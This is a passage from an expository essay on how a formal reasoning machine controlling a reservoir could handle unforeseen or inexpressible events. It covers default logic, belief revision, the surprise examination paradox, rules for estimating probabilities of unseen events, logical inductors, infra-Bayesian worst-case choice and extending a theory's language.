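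The machine cannot even prove that its beliefs would remain consistent if it added E to them. T + E is inconsistent exactly when T proves ¬E, so "T + E is consistent" is the same claim as "E is possible", which the machine never proves.

### When an observation contradicts the theory

Now suppose T contains the axiom about the overflow channel, so T proves ¬E. In season 99, debris blocks the channel and the gauge shows mark 10. The machine then adds E to T, which makes the theory inconsistent.

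The machine can now prove any sentence φ. From E it infers "E or φ", and from this and ¬E it infers φ. It can therefore prove both that opening the emergency gate is safe and that it is unsafe. If the machine acts on the first relevant proof it finds, the order of its search determines what happens to the valley. Planning ahead would not have helped, because T refuted E and so already proved E → φ for every φ, including contradictory instructions.

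The machine could look for a proof of ¬E before recording E. Here it would find one quickly, but it would still need a way to decide what to believe instead.

### Default rules

One remedy is to replace the axiom about the channel with a rule that allows exceptions. Reiter (1979) proposed a logic for such rules in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*. He regarded their conclusions as beliefs that later observations may change or overturn.

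TU Dresden's *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017) gives the example "normally birds fly". If we have derived that an animal is a bird, and it is consistent to suppose that it flies, we may conclude that it flies. The reservoir machine could have the rule "if n is a season, and it is consistent to suppose that the water stays at or below mark 9 in season n, conclude that it does".

Before season 99, the machine uses this rule to conclude ¬E. Once it records E, ¬E is no longer consistent with its records, so the rule does not apply to season 99 and no contradiction follows. The rule still applies to season 100. Logicians call this reasoning *nonmonotonic* because a new fact can remove a conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic a new axiom never removes a theorem.

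The supposition has to be consistent with everything the machine ends up believing, including what it concludes from other defaults. Reiter deals with this circularity by starting from a guess. As *Reiter's logic for default reasoning* sets out, we take a candidate set X of beliefs and build the smallest set that contains:

- the known facts
- every logical consequence of its own members
- the conclusion of each default whose starting condition is in the set, provided that X does not contain the negation of what the default supposes.

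If the result is X itself, X is an *extension*, an acceptable set of beliefs.

There may be more than one extension. Suppose the machine also has the rule "normally, the water passes mark 9 after a winter of heavy snow". After such a winter, one extension contains E and another contains ¬E. *On the Comparison of Theories* (Poole, 1985) proposes preferring the more specific explanation, which here favours the rule about snowy winters over the rule about all seasons. This doesn't help when neither rule is more specific, for example when one covers snowy winters and the other covers seasons when all the pumps are running.

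Default logic also lets the machine apply a default only if its beliefs do not contradict the default's assumptions, and T provides no test for this. If those beliefs include Peano arithmetic, no program can always decide whether the condition holds, and a consistent machine can never prove that it holds for its own theory. A real controller could search for a contradiction until a deadline, apply the default if it finds none, and withdraw the conclusion if it finds one later.

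Some defaults are especially risky for unseen events. Reiter's earlier survey, *On Reasoning by Default*, includes the *closed-world assumption*, under which a system treats any statement it cannot prove as false. This works well for a railway timetable, where a train that isn't listed usually doesn't run. If the reservoir machine applied the assumption to an undecided E, it would conclude that the water will stay below mark 9 merely because its axioms cannot prove E.

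### Belief revision

Defaults help only where the designer expected exceptions. An observation can still contradict an ordinary axiom that looked certain. *Belief revision* is a general method for repairing a theory after such a contradiction.

In *On the logic of theory change*, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) studied *contraction*, which removes a sentence from a theory, and *revision*, which adds one. To revise T by E, the machine contracts T until it no longer implies ¬E, then adds E. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, their model and its later developments still form the core of research on belief revision.

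Contraction usually involves a choice. Suppose the relevant axioms are:

- A: The overflow channel is clear.
- B: If the overflow channel is clear, the water does not pass mark 9.
- C: Pump 2 works.

A and B together imply ¬E, so the machine has to give up at least one of them. The largest sets of these axioms that do not imply ¬E are {A, C} and {B, C}. In *partial meet contraction*, the machine selects one or more of these sets and keeps only the axioms that all the selected sets share.

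| Selected sets | Axioms kept | What follows once E is added |
|---|---|---|
| {B, C} | B and C | Something has blocked the channel |
| {A, C} | A and C | The channel is clear but cannot hold the water at mark 9 |
| Both | C | Nothing about the channel |

The machine keeps C in every case, since the pump has nothing to do with the contradiction. But it would send a crew to the channel in the first case, and in the second it would need another way to release the water. T doesn't specify which set to select. Alchourrón and colleagues study selections based on a ranking of the sets, but somebody has to provide the ranking. The designer might rank laws of hydraulics above reports about the state of a channel.

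The machine also has to find out which sets imply ¬E, and this raises the same difficulty as checking a default. The designer could limit revision to a short list of axioms about equipment and water, written in a language simple enough for a program to check.

Revision also always accepts the new sentence, so if the gauge is faulty, the machine will give up a true axiom to accept a false reading. The machine would do better to record "the gauge showed mark 10" and include "the gauge is accurate" among the axioms it may give up.

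Revision also changes how the machine has to plan. While T refutes E, the machine can't use the deduction theorem to make a useful forecast, because T proves every implication that starts with E. It would have to apply its revision rule in advance and see what follows from, say, B, C and E. But T would still prove that E, an axiom of this revised theory, is false. The designer may be confident that the machine will revise its beliefs sensibly, but the machine cannot share this confidence until it has given up the axiom that turned out to be wrong.

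### The surprise examination

Someone can announce that an event will happen and that the listeners will not foresee it. In the best-known example, a teacher tells the class that there will be an examination next week, on a day the pupils will not know in advance. The pupils reason that it can't be on Friday, because if it hadn't happened by Thursday night, they would know it was the next day. With Friday excluded, it can't be on Thursday either, and so on back to Monday. They conclude that there will be no surprise examination, and are surprised when it takes place on Wednesday.

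Nearly a hundred papers had appeared on this puzzle without reaching agreement, according to Chow's *The Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox* (1998). One approach is to interpret "know" as "prove in the pupils' theory". Chow explains that the announcement, S, then has to refer to itself. If S only meant that the pupils cannot deduce the day from "there will be an examination this week", they could rule out Friday but not Thursday. To rule out Thursday, they also have to use the claim that they will be surprised. The diagonal lemma provides a suitable self-referential S. The forum post *bounded surprise exam paradox* points out that this isn't a liar paradox, because S refers to what the pupils can prove, not to its own truth.

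Suppose that the only possible days are Monday and Tuesday. S then means "the examination is on Monday or Tuesday, and nobody can use T and S to prove the day before it comes". Chow sets out an argument that Frederic Fitch published in 1964:

1. If S holds and there is no examination on Monday, it is on Tuesday. T proves this, and also proves that it is provable.
2. So the pupils could prove on Monday night that the examination is on Tuesday. S rules this out, so if S holds, the examination is on Monday.
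3. Line 2 is itself a proof from S that the examination is on Monday, and the pupils could find it on Sunday. S rules this out too, so T refutes S.

In this version, the announcement contradicts itself. The teacher then seems to be at fault for the pupils' mistake, even though a teacher who makes the announcement and holds the examination on Monday does surprise them. Chow replies that the pupils' argument needs this strong reading of the announcement, but the examination only makes them feel surprised.

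### Kritchman and Raz's analysis

Kritchman and Raz (2010), in *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, attribute the paradox to translating "know" as "prove". If S contradicts itself, the pupils can use it to prove both that the examination is on Monday and that it is on Tuesday, but we would not then say that they know the day. Kritchman and Raz therefore count the pupils as knowing the day only if they can prove that the examination is on that day and cannot prove that it is on any other.

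With this change, the two-day argument becomes:

1. If there is no examination on Monday, the pupils can prove on Monday night that it is on Tuesday.
2. They therefore know the day, unless they can also prove that it was on Monday. If T contains no other information about the date, they can do this only if T + S is inconsistent.
3. So S implies that *if T + S is consistent*, the examination is on Monday.
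4. To conclude on Sunday that the examination is on Monday, the pupils would have to prove in T + S that T + S is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, they cannot do this unless it is inconsistent.

If T is consistent, the teacher can hold the examination on Monday and the announcement will be true. In a five-day week, the pupils can rule out Friday if they assume that T is consistent, but they cannot also rule out Thursday without proving that assumption.

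Kritchman and Raz also use the pupils' reasoning to give a new proof of Gödel's second theorem. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a number is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Gregory Chaitin showed that for some length L, a consistent T cannot prove that any specific number has complexity above L. But there are too few programs of length L or less to produce every number from 0 to 2^(L+1), so at least one number in this range has complexity above L. Let m be how many such numbers the range contains.

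If m were 1, T could prove that all the other numbers have short programs, and so that the remaining one has complexity above L. If T is consistent, Chaitin's result rules out such a proof, so m is at least 2. If T could prove its own consistency, it would prove that m is at least 2, then rule out 2, 3, and so on by the same reasoning until no value was left. The possible values of m correspond to the days of the week. Every step of the elimination uses T's proof of its own consistency.

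### Objections to the analysis

A weakness of this solution is that sensible pupils already trust their theory. Anyone who believes that T + S is consistent can infer from line 3 that the examination is on Monday, and will not be surprised. In a five-day week, such pupils would know by Wednesday night to expect a Thursday examination. Kritchman and Raz say that pupils who believe in consistency can exclude Friday but need a *proof* of consistency to exclude Thursday.

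A defender could answer that the announcement is only about proofs in T + S, and that trusting this theory is different from proving something in it. If the pupils add the consistency of T + S as an axiom, they have a new theory, and the teacher can make a new announcement about it. This answer is coherent, but it makes the announcement much more technical than what a teacher would normally mean.

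Chow also describes a version of the paradox that uses knowledge instead of proof. Suppose the pupils know only truths, know the logical consequences of what they know, and know on Sunday that they will still know the announcement on Monday night. They can then exclude Tuesday, and so know on Sunday that the examination is on Monday, which contradicts the announcement. Gödel's theorem cannot block this version, because no step in the argument requires a consistency proof.

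Philosophers most often reject the assumption that the pupils know the announcement at all. "It is raining, but John does not know that it is raining" may be true, but John cannot know it. Likewise, the pupils cannot know "there will be an examination tomorrow, but you do not know that", even if it is true and a reliable teacher tells them.

This explanation works better for human pupils, who can reasonably assume that what they know is true. Kritchman and Raz's analysis fits the reservoir machine better because the machine cannot assume that what it proves is true.

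### Unforeseeable and unprecedented events

An event is unforeseeable for the machine if the machine cannot prove beforehand that it will happen at the time it does. Such an event need not be unprecedented. The pupils have taken many examinations, so a surprise examination is an ordinary event on an unforeseeable day. Similarly, if an engineer tests the reservoir machine by stopping a pump without warning, in a way the machine has recorded ten times before, the machine can have its response ready even though it cannot predict the day.

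Filling the reservoir to mark 10 according to a plan would be unprecedented but foreseeable if T proves that the plan will work. If T leaves E undecided, water above mark 9 in season 99 would be both unprecedented and unforeseeable. The machine could still prepare a response in advance, but it would have to derive it from its axioms about water, because its records contain no earlier case to copy.

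## Giving a probability to something never observed

How much the reservoir machine should spend on preparing for high water depends on how likely high water is. If T leaves E ("the water passes mark 9 in season 99") undecided, the machine cannot get this probability from a proof, because an event may be undecided whether its chance is one in three or one in a million. The machine has to choose a credence, and it needs further assumptions to derive one from 98 seasons without high water.

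### Laplace's rule

In the 18th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed the *rule of succession*. If an event has happened n times in N trials, the probability that it will happen in the next trial is (n + 1)/(N + 2). The water passed mark 9 in 0 of 98 seasons, so the rule gives E a probability of 1/100.

To derive this, suppose that every season has the same unknown chance θ of high water, and that the seasons are independent given θ. Suppose also that before looking at the records, the machine considers all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. We can simulate these assumptions by drawing random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, first θ and then one number for each season. A season has high water if its number is below θ.

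After 98 seasons without high water, θ is the smallest of 99 random numbers. These numbers divide the line from 0 to 1 into 100 gaps. The number for season 99 is equally likely to have any rank among them, so it is equally likely to land in each gap. Only one gap is below θ, so the probability of high water is 1/100.

The same reasoning gives a probability of 99/(99 + m) that the next m seasons will all stay at or below mark 9. The machine should therefore assign probability 1/2 to the water rising above mark 9 at some point in the next 99 seasons. Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise. According to *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), he believed the sun had risen on 1,826,213 days, so his rule gives a probability of 1 in 1,826,215 that it will not rise tomorrow.

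The assumption of a constant unknown chance can also be expressed as a condition on the machine's credences. Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, explains Bruno de Finetti's theorem that such a chance exists if the credences are *exchangeable*. Credences are exchangeable if two histories with the same number of high-water seasons are equally probable, whatever their order. The condition is unreasonable if the river is changing. If the water had crept up from mark 3 to just below mark 9 over the 98 seasons, Laplace's rule would still give 1/100, because it uses only the number of times the water passed mark 9. A machine with axioms about a rising inflow should use those axioms instead of the rule.

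Treating all values of θ as equally likely is also a substantial assumption, since it implies a credence of 1/2 in a level above mark 9 before there are any records. The result also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. For t possible outcomes, Laplace's rule gives an outcome that has occurred n times in N seasons a probability of (n + 1)/(N + t). If the machine sorts levels into four outcomes (low, medium, high and above mark 9), the probability of a level above mark 9 after 98 seasons without one is 1/102 instead of 1/100. That difference is small, but with no records the probability would be 1/4 instead of 1/2.

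### Why a prior of zero never rises

Laplace's assumptions give probability 0 to the hypothesis that the water will never pass mark 9. The hypothesis requires θ to be exactly 0, and spreading probability evenly over a continuous range gives each exact value probability 0. The machine would still give the hypothesis probability 0 after 98 million seasons without high water.

Bayes' rule shows why. For a hypothesis H and data D,

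P(H given D) = P(D given H) × P(H) / P(D).

If the prior P(H) is 0, the right side is 0 for any data with positive probability. If the data also have probability 0, the formula divides by zero and gives no answer.

Evidence can raise a very small prior. Suppose the machine starts with odds of one to a million that debris has blocked the overflow channel. It then makes two independent observations, each a thousand times more probable if the channel is blocked than if it is clear. The odds are now even. If the machine had started with a probability of 0, the observations would not have changed it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concludes that every possible hypothesis needs a prior above zero. Similar advice is known as *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

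The designer could follow this advice by giving "never" a prior of 1/2 and spreading the other half evenly over the values of θ. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* shows that the probability of a first exception after n trials is then 1/(n + 2)². For n = 98, this is 1/10,000, because the probability of "never" has risen to 99/100, and the probability of high water next season if "never" is false is 1/100, as before.

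Two reasonable priors therefore give answers that differ by a factor of 100, and the 98 seasons provide little evidence for choosing between them. A flood barrier that costs a thousandth of the damage it would prevent is worth buying at a probability of 1/100 but not at 1/10,000.

### Three rules for a new kind of stoppage

The 20 recorded pump stoppages are of four kinds, which occurred 10, 6, 3 and 1 times. Laplace's rule for four outcomes gives these kinds probabilities of 11/24, 7/24, 4/24 and 2/24. These probabilities add up to 1, so a fifth kind has probability 0.

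In 1838, the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed adding one more category for everything not yet seen. Under his rule, if N trials have produced t kinds of outcome, the next trial produces a new kind with probability 1/(N + t + 1). For the pumps, this is 1/25.

A different rule comes from drawing balls from an urn that starts with one black ball. When we draw a coloured ball, we put it back with another of the same colour. When we draw the black ball, we put it back with a ball of a new colour. After 20 draws there are 21 balls, one of them black, so the probability of a new colour is 1/21. If we give the black ball a weight θ instead of 1, the probability of a new colour after N draws is θ/(N + θ). Here θ is a parameter of the rule, not the chance of high water. Probabilists call this the *Chinese restaurant process*, because the draws are like guests who tend to join crowded tables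 but occasionally start a new one. The rule is also named after the geneticist Warren Ewens, who published the corresponding formula for whole samples in 1972, and Jim Pitman, who extended it.

The *Good–Turing estimate* is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by N. *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953) credits the basic formula to Alan Turing. Suppose that one of the 20 stoppages, picked at random, had come last. It would have been of a new kind if and only if no other stoppage was of its kind. This is true of 1 of the 20, so the estimated probability that the next stoppage will be of a new kind is 1/20.

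The three rules nearly agree on these records. They disagree if we change the counts to 10, 7, 1, 1 and 1:

| Stoppages of each kind | De Morgan | Chinese restaurant, θ = 1 | Good–Turing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 3, 1 | 1/25 = 0.040 | 1/21 ≈ 0.048 | 1/20 = 0.050 |
| 10, 7, 1, 1, 1 | 1/26 ≈ 0.038 | 1/21 ≈ 0.048 | 3/20 = 0.150 |

The restaurant rule uses only the total number of stoppages, which is still 20. Good–Turing uses the number of kinds seen once, which has risen from one to three. De Morgan's answer falls because there are now five kinds. Under his rule, each new kind lowers the probability of finding another. This is hard to defend, since a run of new kinds suggests that there are more to find.

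Good–Turing makes better use of the evidence here, but its estimate relies on only three kinds seen once. Under the restaurant rule with θ = 1, the average number of such kinds is exactly 1, but about 8% of records would have three or more. The changed counts are therefore only moderate evidence against that rule. Good warned that his results are less reliable when few kinds have been seen once. They also require a random sample, and the stoppages of an ageing pump may not be one.

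### Repairing the Good–Turing estimate

Good–Turing also estimates the probability that the next stoppage will belong to a kind seen r times. The formula is (r + 1) times the number of kinds seen r + 1 times, divided by N. In the original records, no kind has occurred twice, so the kind that occurred once gets probability 0. The other three kinds also get 0, because no kind has occurred 4, 7 or 11 times. The formula gives the missing 19/20 to kinds seen 2, 5 or 9 times, but the records contain no such kinds. If every recorded kind had occurred at least twice, the estimate for a new kind would also be 0.

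Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet (2022), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems*, call such estimates absurd. Good's remedy was to smooth the counts before using them, for example by fitting a curve. A more systematic remedy is to add a second parameter, α, to the restaurant rule. If the records contain k kinds, the probability of a new one becomes

(θ + kα)/(θ + N), with α at least 0 and less than 1.

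This is the original restaurant rule when α = 0. If α is above 0, each new kind discovered raises the probability of discovering more, which corrects the fault in De Morgan's rule.

The restaurant rule's formula gives the Good–Turing estimate when θ is 0 and α is the share of kinds seen exactly once. This share is 1/4 for the original counts and 3/5 for the changed ones, so the formula gives 1/20 and 3/20. More generally, Favaro, Nipoti and Teh (2014) proved in *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* that, in large samples, the two-parameter rule gives nearly the same answers as a suitably smoothed Good–Turing estimate.

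The disagreement over the changed counts is therefore largely about α, which governs how quickly rare kinds keep appearing. Balocchi and colleagues show that, if the model is correct, data will eventually reveal α but never θ. Twenty stoppages are too few to determine either, so the designer should try several values and check whether the machine's decision changes.

### Probabilities for kinds without names

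Zabell ignores what the kinds of stoppage are and considers only which observations belong together. This avoids the seemingly impossible task of assigning probabilities in advance to kinds that nobody has thought of. For five stoppages, the machine might record that the first and fourth were alike, the second and third were alike, and the fifth was unlike the others.

His symmetry assumption is that two such groupings are equally probable if they have the same number of groups of each size, regardless of the order of the stoppages or the nature of each kind. John Kingman proved in 1978 that any credences with this symmetry are a mixture of simple models. In each model, the most common kind has a fixed frequency, as does the second most common, and so on. A model may also leave some probability for kinds that occur only once. The machine can therefore have a credence about how frequent the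 most common kind is without knowing which kind that will be.

De Morgan's rule breaks this symmetry if t counts the kinds seen so far, which is how he used it. Consider three stoppages:

- The first two are alike and the third is different. De Morgan's rule gives this a probability of 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6.
- The first is different and the last two are alike. The probability is 1/3 × 2/5 = 2/15.

Both histories contain one group of two and one group of one, so the restaurant rule with θ = 1 gives each a probability of 1/6. Zabell instead fixes t at the number of kinds known before sampling began. If that number is 0, De Morgan's formula for a new kind becomes the restaurant rule with θ = 1. This gives De Morgan's idea a justification he did not provide, although it supports 1/21 for the pumps, not his 1/25.

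The machine can give a credence of 1/21 to "stoppage 21 will be of a kind not yet recorded", even though it has no sentence about mussels. If mussels stop a pump, that credence covered the event without identifying it. The machine can do this only because it was already counting stoppages and can tell whether two are of the same kind. If the mussels changed the taste of the water without stopping a pump, the machine would not have set aside any probability for that event under any of these rules.

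### Solomonoff's universal prior

All of these rules miss some patterns. For example, Laplace's rule cannot detect that high water comes every 99 seasons, because it ignores the order of observations. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every pattern a computer program can produce.

A program can be chosen at random by tossing a coin for each of its bits, then run on a universal computer, which can run any program. The prior probability of a sequence of observations is the probability that the program's output starts with that sequence. A 20-bit program whose output does so contributes 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, to this probability. Every computable hypothesis therefore has positive weight, and hypotheses with shorter programs have more weight.

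"The water never passes mark 9" and "the water passes mark 9 for the first time in season 99" both fit the records perfectly. The first has a short program, but the second needs a program that also specifies the number 99, so it will usually have a lower weight. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) discusses a well-known philosophical version of this puzzle, comparing "all emeralds are green" with "all emeralds found until 2020 are green, and later ones are blue". Emeralds found before 2020 support both equally, so any preference has to come from the prior.

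Solomonoff's prior can favour "never" while still giving an exception some probability, which avoids the zero-prior problem for computable hypotheses. The prior gives more weight to shorter programs, but which programs are short depends on the choice of universal computer. Changing the computer changes the weights by at most a constant factor, which matters little after enough data but could matter a great deal for a single decision about season 99.

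No program can compute this prior exactly, because no general method can determine which programs eventually produce the right output and which run forever without doing so. A practical approximation considers only some programs and runs them for a limited time, so other hypotheses may get a weight of 0 again.

### Logical inductors and undecided sentences

A computer can run a logical inductor, the market of credences described earlier, though only very slowly. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it has a property called *non-dogmatism*. Write P∞(φ) for the value that the credence in φ approaches over time. Then:

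- If T does not prove φ, P∞(φ) is less than 1.
- If T does not refute φ, P∞(φ) is greater than 0.

To see why the second part holds, suppose that T does not refute φ but φ's price falls towards 0. A trader with $1 could buy one share when the price is below 50 cents, another when it is below 25 cents, and so on, collecting an unlimited number of shares for at most $1. Since T never refutes φ, each share could still be worth $1. The trader would therefore exploit the market, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out. The same argument applied to ¬φ proves the first part.

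If T leaves E undecided, the limiting credence in E is therefore strictly between 0 and 1. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that this makes it easy to condition on a sentence not yet proved or disproved. The credences conditional on E also form a logical inductor for T + E. This result is a probabilistic counterpart of the deduction theorem, which let the machine work out in advance what it would believe after high water.

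This guarantee, like a logical inductor's others, concerns only the long run, so a designer who needs a positive credence in E before season 99 has to require it separately.

### When every hypothesis is false

Avoiding zero priors helps only with the hypotheses that the machine holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines *realizability* as the assumption that the true environment has nonzero probability in the agent's prior. The reservoir machine is a small part of its environment, so it cannot hold an exact model of the river, the valley and its own computations.

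Suppose the water at another reservoir passes the top mark in every odd-numbered season and stays below it in every even-numbered season. The controller there has only two hypotheses, with equal weight: the chance of high water is 1/10 every season, or it is 9/10 every season.

1. Before season 1, its probability of high water is 1/2.
2. The water is high. This is nine times more probable on the second hypothesis, which now has weight 9/10.
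3. Before season 2, the probability of high water is (9/10 × 9/10) + (1/10 × 1/10) = 0.82.
4. The water is low, and the weights return to 1/2 each.

The cycle then repeats forever, so the controller gives high water a probability of 82% before every dry season. Neither weight ever reaches 0, but no hypothesis describes the alternation.

If a hypothesis has prior weight w, a Bayesian mixture gives any sequence of observations at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. This guarantees that, even here, the controller predicts almost as well over time as its best hypothesis, but both of its hypotheses are poor.

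The guarantee for predictions does not extend to actions. AIXI is an idealised agent that chooses its actions using Solomonoff's prior, and *Embedded Agency* notes that existing proofs that it acts well assume realizability. One reason for the difference is that an agent sees the results of only the actions it takes, so a false hypothesis about an untried action can go uncorrected, just as a spurious proof can.

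### Using sets of probabilities

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment, Vanessa Kosoy describes *infra-Bayesianism* as a mathematical framework for dealing with non-realizability in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. She developed it with Alex Appel. A hypothesis in this framework is a convex set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe one property of the environment and leave the rest open. Convex means that every mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set.

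*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* describes a stream of bits in which every other bit is 0. An agent can learn this regularity without modeling the remaining bits. The controller in our example could likewise hypothesize that the water stays low in even seasons, without claiming anything about odd seasons. This hypothesis is true and would stop the confident mistakes.

When a set contains several distributions, the agent does not average over them. It chooses the plan with the highest expected payoff under the worst distribution in the set. Suppose the reservoir machine can leave the valley as it is, put up flood barriers or evacuate everyone. None of these actions affects the water. Let p be the probability that the water passes mark 9:

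| Action | Payoff if it does not pass | Payoff if it does | Expected payoff, p = 1/100 | Worst case, p from 0 to 1/5 | Worst case, p from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −90 | **9** | −10 | −90 |
| Put up barriers | 8 | −2 | 7.9 | **6** | −2 |
| Evacuate | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **2** |

If the machine uses Laplace's value of 1/100 for p, it does nothing. If it is given only that p is at most 1/5, it puts up the barriers. If it has no upper bound on p, it evacuates the valley, and it would do so every season until it received some information about p.

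According to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), this way of choosing follows from natural axioms about preferences, and convex sets were used to represent belief before infra-Bayesianism. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that Kosoy and Appel's framework also adds an offset to the probability component of each member of a set. The offset is a fixed amount added to the expected payoff. After an observation, it records the payoff expected in the cases the observation ruled out. Without it, the worst-case choice after an observation could conflict with the plan that looked best beforehand.

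### Is worst-case choice too cautious?

One objection to a worst-case rule is that it treats the world as an opponent, whereas people leave many things to chance and expect some good luck along with the bad. Suppose an action is worth 1,000 under almost every distribution in the set but 5.9 under one of them, and a safe alternative is always worth 6. The rule would reject the first action. It also can't rank the actions if the set includes a meteor strike that makes them all equally worthless, because they then have the same worst case.

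Infra-Bayesianism partly addresses this by giving prior weights to different sets. The agent assumes the worst within each set, then takes the weighted average of the results. A set consisting only of the meteor strike adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it does not affect the choice. For the valley, suppose the machine gives a weight of 9/10 to "p is at most 1/50" and 1/10 to "p could be anything". The values are then −1.8 for doing nothing, 6.82 for the barriers and 2 for evacuating. The machine puts up the barriers, although the second set alone would have made it evacuate.

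This makes the rule less extreme, but someone still has to choose the sets and the weights. In the valley example, the machine would do nothing only if it gave "p could be anything" a weight below about 1/441. The theory's guarantee is also modest. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* studies agents that repeatedly choose between actions with uncertain payoffs. It compares their payoffs with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, which is an easier target than the payoff of the best action in hindsight. An agent that meets this target may still get much less than it could have if the world is better than the worst case.

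A designer can make the machine less cautious by giving it a narrower set of probabilities. If the machine treats 1/10,000 and 1/100, the answers from our two priors, as the limits on p, the worst case is 1/100 and it does nothing. The barriers are the better worst-case choice only if the set includes values of p above 1/45. The designer therefore needs a reason to include or exclude values above 1/45, but not an exact probability for high water. The 98 recorded seasons provide such a reason only if season 99 is like them.

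## Events the machine has no words for

Season 99 may also bring an event the machine cannot describe, such as mussels clogging the intake pipe and stopping a pump. The machine can record the effects on the flow and the pump, but not the mussels, because its language has no term for living organisms.

### Missing sentences and undecided sentences

T's proofs and the machine's credences apply only to sentences of T's language. "Mussels are growing in the pipe" is not one of them, so it has no code number among those of T's sentences. T therefore neither proves nor refutes it, the box cannot apply to it, and a logical inductor cannot assign it a probability. Default rules and belief revision do not help, because they only let the machine choose among sentences it already has.

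The soundness schema has the same gap, since it covers only sentences of the present language. If an infallible logician told us that T is sound, we could rely on everything the machine proves about water, but we would learn nothing about mussels, because the language has no word for them.

An undecided sentence, such as "the water passes mark 9", is easier to deal with than one the machine can't express, because more axioms can settle it. Adding axioms doesn't let the machine express a missing sentence unless they introduce new vocabulary.

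A theory can decide every sentence of its language even when that language can't describe most of what happens. We saw that the arithmetic of addition alone decides every sentence it can express. But its language is too weak to say that a number is prime, so it can't express the claim that there are infinitely many primes.

### Markose's proposal

Gödel's theorem shows how to construct a sentence that a given theory cannot prove, and some people have hoped this could be a source of new ideas. The economist Sheri Markose (2017), in *Complex Type 4 Structure Changing Dynamics of Digital Agents*, argues that agents made of code need Gödel's construction to produce anything outside a fixed repertoire. If she is right, the reservoir machine might be able to work out for itself how to deal with mussels.

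Her argument uses a version of the construction that Emil Post published in 1944. We number all computer programs and take a list of programs that never halt when they receive their own number as input. The list may be infinite, as long as a computer can generate it. We then write a program that searches the list for its input number and halts if it finds that number. We call this program's number i.

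If i were on the list, program i would halt on input i. But the list contains only programs that do not halt on their own numbers, so i is not on the list. The search therefore never finds i, so program i does not halt on its own number. This makes it a program of the right type that is missing from the list. We can add i to the list and repeat the construction forever.

Markose applies this to a game between a parasite and its host, or between a firm and its regulator. An opponent she calls the Liar can defeat any action it can predict. When both players recognise this, no program can compute the outcome. She concludes that each player has to choose an action outside the known ones, which leads to an arms race of innovations.

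Post's construction is valid, but the number it outputs was already the code of a program in the same programming language. It is new only in that it was not on our list. Gödel's sentence G is likewise already a sentence of T's language. If the reservoir machine kept adding such sentences to its axioms, it could prove more and more about numbers but would still have no word for mussels.

Markose also claims that there is only one mathematical way to find an action that is not on a known list. This is too strong, because the lists of known actions in her game are finite, and anyone can find an action that is not on a finite list. One way is to write a program whose output on input 1 is larger than that of every listed program. Neither this program nor Post's is likely to help with a blocked pipe.

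In *Gödelian embodied self-referential genomic intelligence* (2025), Markose extends the proposal to the immune system. She suggests that immune cells keep a copy of the body's gene codes and detect an attack on those codes by forming a counterpart of the Gödel sentence, which leads to new antibodies. She acknowledges that parts of this are conjecture. The biology she describes is closer to preparing for an event the body has not seen than for one it has no way to represent. The body recombines genes to produce a vast range of receptors before it meets the viruses they will recognise, but it encodes all of them in the same genetic alphabet.

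### Adding a word

A word for mussels has to come from somewhere other than T's proofs. An engineer might supply it, or the machine might have a component that invents terms. The designer cannot choose the word in advance, but can choose the procedure for adding it:

1. Detect that the present language does not fit.
2. Add a term.
3. Add axioms for the term.
4. Check what happens to the old results.
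5. Decide which of the machine's general rules apply to the term.

A fall in the flow does not by itself show that the machine lacks a word for the cause, because the cause may be a familiar one that the machine has not identified. The evidence is stronger if inspections have ruled out every cause the machine can name, or if its best explanation needs another exception each season.

The term itself is easy to add. Let M(n) mean "mussels are growing in the pipe in season n". A program can generate as many new symbols as we like, so the difficult part is connecting M to the rest of what the machine knows. This takes some means of observing mussels, such as a camera in the pipe, as well as axioms like these:

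- **Effect.** If M(n), the flow is lower in season n + 1 than in season n.
- **Persistence.** If M(n) and nobody cleans the pipe in season n, then M(n + 1).
- **Record.** M(99).

If the designer instead defined M in the old vocabulary, for example as "the flow fell in season n and no pump was worn", M would add nothing to what the machine can express, because we could replace M with its definition wherever it occurs.

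### Checking the old results

Let T′ be the enlarged theory. T′ is a *conservative extension* of T if T already proves every sentence of the old language that T′ proves. A conservative extension of a consistent theory is consistent, because absurdity, ⊥, is a sentence of the old language.

Adding only the effect and persistence axioms gives a conservative extension of T. Replacing M(n) with 0 = 1 throughout any proof of an old sentence leaves that sentence unchanged and turns both axioms into implications whose "if" part is false. T can prove these implications, so it can also prove the old sentence.

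This argument fails once the record M(99) is added, because M(99) would become 0 = 1. Together with the effect axiom, M(99) implies that the flow will be lower in season 100 than in season 99, which T might not have been able to prove before. This is an improvement, because a word that never changed a prediction about water would not help to run the pumps. The designer should therefore check that the axioms about mussels prove nothing new about numbers alone, and that each new conclusion about water depends on an observation. These checks are more useful than requiring the whole extension to be conservative.

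An observation in the new vocabulary may also contradict an old axiom. If T contains "only debris can block the intake", a camera image of mussels blocking it makes T′ inconsistent, and the machine has to revise its beliefs as it would for any other contradiction.

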